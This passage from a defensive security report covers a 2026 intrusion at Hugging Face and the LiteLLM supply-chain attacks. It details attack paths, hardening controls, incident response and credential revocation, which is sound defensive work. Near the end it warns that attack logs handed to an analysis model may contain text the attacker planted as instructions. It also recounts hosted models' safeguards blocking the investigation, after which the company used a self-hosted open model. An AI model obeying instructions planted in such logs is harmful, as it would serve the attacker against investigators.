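
The number of actions is a poor measure of the damage, since most of them failed. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) assigns only 271 actions to the phases in which the intruder moved through internal systems. Delinea, which sells tools for managing credentials, also writes that ten of the 12 steps in the escalation were simple reads, although its diagram labels only four of them that way. It is right about the overall pattern, which is that once inside the worker, the intruder relied mostly on valid credentials and existing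 permissions.

The worker's dataset loader had two flaws. The first let a dataset's configuration name a file on the worker's disk as if it were part of the dataset. The loader checked web addresses against a list of permitted ones but did not check local files. The intruder could therefore read the worker's environment variables, which included cloud keys and a database password, without running any code. The second let a configuration run code.

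Delinea and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* give the times of the main steps, all on 11 July:

| Time (UTC) | What the intruder obtained |
|---|---|
| 10:10 | The token that identified the worker to Kubernetes |
| 19:53 | Administrator rights on the node |
| 19:59 | Read access to an internal database |
| 20:23 to 21:32 | The cluster's stored secrets, including one object with 136 keys |
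| 21:23 | Entry to the company's private network |
| 22:43 | Administrator rights on two clusters within one second, and later on others |

The step from one node to the first two clusters took less than three hours.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns against treating "no unauthorised software shipped" as if it meant that the intruder had no power to change anything. Hugging Face's findings are easier to judge with access and changes in separate columns:

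| | What the intruder could reach | What Hugging Face found about changes |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' content | Five datasets that seem connected to the test's challenges and solutions | No tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces |
| Internal database | Read access, including records of searches | No writes and no sign of bulk copying |
| Source code | Write access to a few internal repositories, where the intruder opened a pull request | No unauthorised change that shipped |
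| Published images and packages | Not stated | They matched their expected hashes |

People other than the intruder may have seen the stolen material. HiddenLayer found that the agents had stored it in two public repositories, where anyone could have copied it at the time. It included live credentials and 55 internal configuration objects from a Kubernetes cluster. HiddenLayer also found signs that a container image had been changed but could not determine why. This doesn't contradict Hugging Face's finding, which covers published images.

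Hugging Face closed both paths through the loader and rebuilt the compromised nodes. It blocked every container's access to the metadata service, added stricter rules about which containers may start, and replaced credentials even on clusters the intruder never entered. It also wiped and rebuilt a core cluster as a precaution.

### Cloud credentials within a container's reach

Hugging Face fixed the issues Wiz found in a 2024 test, but in July 2026 its dataset workers could still reach a metadata service and obtain the node's credentials. The earlier fix may have covered only the systems Wiz tested. When a test reveals a weakness in one service, the operator should check every other service that processes uploads for the same weakness.

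The defense is to block all containers from reaching the cloud metadata address, but some AI workloads have legitimate reasons to use it, which helps attackers' requests go unnoticed. Microsoft describes an attack in which a compromised package in a model server's container contacted Azure's metadata service 86 seconds after installation, and the request didn't look unusual. Workload identity solves the problem by giving each program its own short-lived credential, limited to what that program needs.

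Blocking the metadata service doesn't protect keys in environment variables. As Delinea points out, any flaw that lets an attacker read a worker's files exposes at least every credential stored there. An expiry time limits the damage, but often not enough. One cloud credential that HiddenLayer found in the public repositories was valid for about six hours, and the intruder took less than half that time to get from the node to other clusters. A database password in the same collection had no expiry.

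### Broad cluster permissions

Kubernetes lets an operator decide what each program may do in the cluster. At Hugging Face, a storage driver had permission to create containers anywhere in the cluster. The intruder obtained the driver's credentials and, because no rule blocked privileged containers, started one and gained control of the node.

The attack spread to other clusters through an internal connector program. Several clusters shared one credential for it, which had full administrator rights on each of them. Giving each cluster its own credential, with only the rights the connector needed, would have confined the theft to one cluster and let investigators identify which cluster the credential came from.

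*Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, from trackr.live, explains that encrypting the stored secrets would not have helped, because Kubernetes decrypts them for anyone with permission to read them. One of the stolen secrets was a key for signing identity tokens. As with Langflow's signing secret, whoever holds the key can make valid tokens until every service stops accepting it. An operator can keep such a key in a separate service that signs tokens without revealing the key. This service has to check what it signs, or an intruder can request a token from it.

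Narrow permissions stopped some of the attack. Hugging Face's systems denied 84 operations against its credential and key stores, and the node's cloud role did not let the intruder change anything in the cloud account. These limits worked immediately, whereas the company's staff did not cut off access until 13 July.

### Shared container registries

Every node has to download images, but only the system that builds them needs to upload any. In Wiz's tests at Hugging Face and SAP, a tenant's program could do both. An attacker with that access can replace an image that other tenants use and get code into their containers the next time they start, without having to break any isolation.

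The operator can give each tenant a separate part of the registry and let workers download only the images they need. The cluster should also check each image's digest or signature before starting it. The October attack on LiteLLM showed that a signature doesn't help if the intruder controls the build system. Customers' uploads should therefore never run on the machines that build the platform's own images.

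### Flat internal networks

In a flat network, a machine that joins can contact most of the others. One of the 136 keys at Hugging Face let new machines join its private network, which runs on Tailscale's software. The key was meant for automated test machines, and anyone who had it could reuse it. Tailscale (2026) reports that the intruder used it to add 181 of its own machines, each with the same access as a test machine. The intruder did not exploit a flaw in Tailscale's software.

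Tailscale recommends replacing such keys with workload identity. A test machine then proves its identity with a short-lived statement from its cloud provider, leaving no reusable key to steal. Tailscale sells the service in question, but its recommendation suits this case because the intruder used the key mostly from machines outside Hugging Face's cloud.

Network restrictions also protected the main database behind Hugging Face's hub. It accepted connections only over a private link and from listed addresses, and the intruder's two attempts to reach it timed out. At SAP, anyone who could connect to internal services could use them. The safest rule for a worker is to block all connections except the few it needs. Internal services should also require a login in case a network rule fails.

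### Tracing a malicious upload at the insurer

Suppose the insurer lets 40 repair garages upload labelled photographs so that it can adapt the dent-detection model to each garage. The worker that opens the uploads runs on the same Kubernetes cluster as the gateway and the claims server. A programmer has given it permission to start containers, because it launches a separate job for each conversion. A thief with one garage's password then uploads a dataset that exploits a flaw in the worker. Without further controls, the attack could go like this:

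1. The thief runs code in the worker and reads the garage's photographs.
2. The metadata service supplies the node's cloud credentials, which open the storage folders of all 40 garages.
3. The thief uses the worker's permission to start a privileged container, takes over the node and reads the cluster's secrets. These include the gateway's provider keys and the password for the claims database.
4. One of the secrets allows uploads to the image registry, so the thief replaces the chatbot's image. The chatbot runs the thief's code after its next restart.
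5. From the cluster, the thief connects to the office network and tries the stolen passwords on other systems.

The next table shows how far the thief would get if the insurer added one control at a time, and then all four.

| Control | What the thief can no longer do | What the thief can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The metadata service is out of reach, and the worker's identity opens only one garage's folder | Get all the garages' photographs in step 2 | Take over the node in step 3, then get the photographs with the node's credentials |
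| The worker can start only approved, unprivileged jobs and can't read other programs' secrets | Take over the node or read the whole cluster's secrets in step 3 | Get all the garages' photographs, and possibly secrets belonging to other containers on the same node |
| The worker can't upload images, and the cluster starts only images with the insurer's signature | Replace the chatbot's image, unless the thief gains the right to switch off the check | Steal the photographs, keys and passwords |
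| The worker can connect only to its own storage and the Kubernetes control interface | Reach the metadata service, the claims database or the office network from the worker | Take over the node in step 3 and escape the rules that apply only to the worker |
| All four, with a new worker for every upload | Reach other garages' data through any of these routes | Read the uploaded dataset and the worker's own program, and look for a flaw in the kernel |

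The second row matters most for this insurer, because the worker's permission to start containers undoes two of the other controls. The insurer could remove that permission by having a separate program start the conversion jobs. That program would accept only the name of an upload and never open the files.

Using a new worker for each upload prevents a malicious dataset from remaining on a worker until the next garage's photographs arrive. Kernel flaws remain a danger even with all four controls, so the upload workers should not share a node with the gateway or the claims server. The insurer can run each job in a small virtual machine, as it can when converting pickle files.

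## Detecting a compromise and recovering from it

Suppose the insurer's build at noon UTC on 21 October installed LiteLLM 1.107.0, and the new gateway started 15 minutes later. The credential stealer ran as soon as Python started. The damage now depends mainly on how soon somebody notices and what they do first.

### How three compromises came to light

A programming error exposed the March attack on LiteLLM. The malware in version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, and it also started Python itself, so each copy launched another. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* calls this an accidental fork bomb, a chain of processes that multiplies until the machine crashes. FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48 UTC, just under an hour after the upload, according to Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon*. Without the error, the attack might have stayed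 hidden much longer.

The insurer can't count on such mistakes, but it can make sure it notices them. Kubernetes restarts a crashed container automatically, so a crash may leave only a line in a log. The insurer should set alerts for repeated restarts and for sudden jumps in the number of processes. Whoever receives an alert should check what the team installed in the past day before assuming the cause is an ordinary bug.

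In October an outside researcher reported the malicious release 27 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined it 77 minutes after that report. A company that followed security researchers' alerts could have blocked the version in the meantime. The insurer should therefore subscribe to a feed that lists malicious packages, compare it automatically with its SBOMs, and have someone on call who can act on a match.

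At Hugging Face, a language model sorted the security alerts. The company says it discovered the attack by correlating several signals that this system picked out from the daily noise. The attack still ran from 9 to 13 July, including a weekend, before staff cut off the intruder's access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

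Elastic, which sells monitoring software, studied the Hugging Face case and recommends watching for these events:

- A program that processes uploads starts a command shell or a download tool.
- A process collects passwords or keys from files or environment variables.
- Someone uses a credential from an unfamiliar place or for an unusual purpose.
- A recently created program contacts an unfamiliar address.

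Lists of known malicious addresses would have helped less, because the intruder kept moving its control channel between ordinary public services. Elastic demonstrated its alert-sorting tool on mock data based on the public reports, so it hasn't shown that the tool would have caught the real intrusion. The first alert would still suit the insurer, because the worker that opens the garages' photographs doesn't need to start a shell, so false alarms should be rare.

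### The order of response

1. **Find out whether the component ran.** LiteLLM 1.82.7 did nothing until a program loaded it, as Willison notes, while 1.82.8 and 1.107.0 needed only a Python start. If the insurer can't settle the question quickly, it should assume that the malware ran.
2. **Isolate the machine.** The insurer cuts its network connections but leaves it switched on, because a shutdown erases the contents of memory. With the network cut, a backdoor like October's can't download new code.
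3. **Preserve evidence.** The insurer copies the disk, the memory and the logs to storage that the machine can't change. It also has to stop Kubernetes from deleting the container.
4. **Revoke the credentials.** Someone does this from a clean machine, starting with the credentials that could do the most harm.
5. **Rebuild from known good sources.** New credentials go only to the rebuilt machine.
6. **Watch for later use of what was stolen.** A thief may have copied data or created new accounts before the revocation.

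Checking for a malicious package can run its code. In March, LiteLLM told users to check their version with pip, but pip is a Python program, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* points out that starting it was enough to run the malicious startup file. Code editors can also start Python in the background. It is safer to look for the malicious files in the package folder without starting Python, preferably on a copy of the disk.

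Responders isolate affected machines before issuing new credentials because malware on a connected machine can steal the replacements too. An attacker can also steal them with an old credential that still works, which may have happened at Aqua before the March attack.

If the insurer has two people available, one can copy the disk while the other revokes keys. If only one person is available, they should revoke the most dangerous keys before copying the disk, once the machine is isolated, because the October attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. Rebuilding has to wait for the copies because it destroys the evidence.

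### Why uninstalling the package is not enough

To uninstall a package, pip works from a list of the files that came with it. Snyk found the malicious startup file on that list in version 1.82.8, so uninstalling should remove it. But the list can't include anything the malware created once it ran. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* reports that the March malware set up ways to survive on the host and through Kubernetes. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposes Credentials Across AI Ecosystems* therefore advises looking for unfamiliar systemd services (programs that Linux starts automatically) and unauthorised or privileged containers.

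Installing a clean version over the malicious one is risky too, because the installer starts Python. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the October attack, advises users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling. Sonatype, a software-security company quoted by Help Net Security, says that rebuilding from a known clean state may often be safest. The gateway already starts from an image, so rebuilding it takes little more work than repairing it.

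Cleanup cannot recover the stolen secrets. The March malware encrypted the data before sending it, so a recording of the network traffic could show that data left the machine but not which data. The insurer therefore has to treat every credential the malware could reach as stolen.

A rebuild can reinstall the malware if it uses a remaining copy of the compromised package. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that the malicious files remained downloadable from PyPI's delivery network after PyPI deleted the versions from its index. An installer could still fetch them if a lock file records their direct download address, and an internal registry may hold its own copy.

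After the March attack, LiteLLM published hashes for 20 PyPI releases and 20 container images that it had compared with its source code. The hashes help investigators recognise a clean copy, but they are a poor guide to which version to install now, because releases 1.81.16 to 1.82.6 contain the database flaw that attackers tried to exploit in April.

### Finding indirect exposure

The insurer may have installed LiteLLM without anyone choosing it. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* lists DSPy, Agno, Guardrails and Camel-AI among the packages that depend on it directly. No single record covers every machine, so the insurer has to combine several:

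| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lock files and dated SBOMs | The bad version, even as a dependency of another package | Installations that nobody recorded |
| Image digests on each host | Every container started from the malicious image, whatever its tag | Images built on top of it, which have digests of their own |
| Package folders and virtual environments | Copies still on laptops and servers | Copies that someone has since replaced |
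| Installer caches and internal registries | Downloads that remain after an uninstall | Caches that someone has cleared |
| Build logs | Installations on temporary machines that no longer exist | Deleted logs, and steps that didn't record their output |

To find images built on a malicious one, the insurer can search for the hashes of the malicious image's layers, the sets of files that make up an image. Searching by tag would not help, because LiteLLM's "latest" tag now leads to a clean image, but a container started from that tag at noon on 21 October would have kept running the malicious one.

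Build logs need particular care. Comet considers build systems the highest-risk target because they often hold the most powerful credentials and install packages on every run. After the March attack, Comet audited the build pipelines of all its repositories.

LiteLLM published two scripts from its users that search build logs for the malicious versions. They save a lot of work, but an empty result is weaker evidence than it looks:

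- **The default period is too short.** It ends at 12:44 UTC, while PyPI's figures imply that the packages were available until about 13:11. The user also has to change the date, because the scripts search the current day by default.
- **Unreadable logs count as clean.** If a log has been deleted or access is denied, the scripts skip it without a warning.
- **The search pattern is too narrow.** It finds "litellm-1.82.7", which pip prints, but not "litellm==1.82.7", the form used by the installer uv.

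An investigator should set the period to LiteLLM's wider range of 10:39 to 16:00 UTC on 24 March, add the missing form, and list the jobs whose logs are gone.

### Using AI to examine the evidence

Hugging Face gave the full log of more than 17,000 recorded actions to language-model agents, which reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

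Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, which required sending them large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

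Hugging Face writes that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it reported the problem to the providers. It advises choosing and testing a capable model for in-house use before an incident. That seems right, since the same requests could have come from someone planning an attack, and a provider that accepted them from anyone would help attackers as well as defenders.

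The insurer already runs an open model, but its GPU machines may be among the systems under investigation. It needs a separate machine to run the model, and it should check beforehand that the model can handle a sample of attack logs. Those logs contain text the attacker wrote, which could include instructions to the model. The model should therefore have no credentials or network access, and a person should check its main conclusions against the original log.

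### Revoking the gateway's credentials

Besides the secrets stored on a machine and in LiteLLM's database, the October malware took the machine's own cloud credentials from the metadata service, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. An inventory of the insurer's gateway might look like this, with the most harmful credentials first and, where the harm is similar, the longest-lived first:

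| Credential | What a thief could do | How long it stays valid |
|---|---|---|
| Key for the claims server | Look up any customer's claims | Until revoked |
| Administrator's SSH key | Log in to other company servers | Until revoked |
| Cloud credentials of the gateway's machine | Copy backups from cloud storage | Six hours |
| Keys for model providers | Run models at the insurer's expense | Until revoked |
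| Gateway's database password | Read the provider keys, including new ones | Until revoked |
| Gateway's master key | Create new keys and change settings | Until revoked |
| Departments' gateway keys | Use models up to a monthly budget | 90 days |
| Gateway's Kubernetes token | Read the gateway's own settings | One hour |

Changing the master key and database password is less urgent while the gateway and its database are isolated, because a thief can't reach anything that accepts them. But the insurer has to change both before it stores new provider keys, or the thief could read the new keys once the gateway is back online.

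For the cloud credentials, the right order of steps depends on when the insurer discovers the theft. If the malware stole them at 12:15 and the insurer finds out at 14:00, they will still work for more than four hours, so the insurer should tell the cloud provider to reject all sessions that began before the isolation. By the next morning they will have expired, and the remaining task is to check the cloud logs for what a thief did with them.

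Provider keys may deserve higher priority than the size of the bill suggests, because attackers look for them. Wang reports that the October attacker searched LiteLLM's own systems mainly for keys to AI models. A spending limit at each provider reduces the damage done before anyone notices a theft.

The inventory also has to include logs, because anyone who steals them also gets any keys they contain. In March 2026 LiteLLM disclosed a bug that could copy users' keys in readable form into spending logs and monitoring records when a custom guardrail returned the whole request.

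The insurer should not limit the revocation to the credentials implicated by the first theory of the attack. Two days after the October release, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* still gave LiteLLM's early explanation, that the attacker had found a GitHub token in the logs of an exposed internal server. LiteLLM's final account traced the break-in to the master key that had leaked in May. A supplier that had revoked only the credentials covered by the early explanation would have left that key working.

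For each credential, the inventory should also name someone who can revoke it at night. After revoking it, that person should try the old credential from a clean machine, confirm that it no longer works, and record the result. LiteLLM would have found its forgotten master key with this test.

### Later use of the stolen credentials

If somebody tries a revoked key, the failed attempt shows that a thief has a copy and is probably trying the other stolen keys. The insurer should look for such attempts, and for cloud logins from new places, accounts or keys created soon after the theft, and unexpected model use.

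This monitoring has to continue for months. Data from the March attack leaked online in August, and anyone who downloads it can try any key that still works. For the October attack, Martin reported only that Amazon cloud credentials were tested, with no publicly confirmed breach.

Estimates of the damage from TeamPCP's attacks measure different things. The security company CloudSEK linked the March LiteLLM attack to about 2,500 organisations, but SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that this figure is reconstructed exposure and needs independent verification. Australian police say the group's whole campaign, which also hit Trivy and other developer tools, potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations, and that the group stole over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. The Next Web attributed 500,000 stolen credentials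 to the LiteLLM attack, but that figure may therefore cover the whole campaign.

*Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) names the European Commission and GitHub among the campaign's downstream victims and reports that police put the worldwide cost of recovery at hundreds of millions of dollars. Some victims later faced extortion, according to a July FBI advisory cited in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026).

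### The TeamPCP arrests

On 27 August 2026 Australian police announced 14 charges against two men from the Perth area, aged 21 and 23. The investigation, which police ran alongside the FBI, had begun in April with information from security companies. Police allege that both men were "principal participants" in TeamPCP and received payment in cryptocurrency. The charges include unauthorised modification of data and, for one of the men, dealing with the proceeds of crime. Police were still examining the seized data and did not rule out further arrests.

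The arrests don't make the stolen credentials safe. Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence group, quoted by Vicens, describes TeamPCP as a community of skilled individuals around a common centre, so other members may have copies. LiteLLM was attacked in October, eight weeks after the charges, and the attacker was still unidentified when Martin reported on it.
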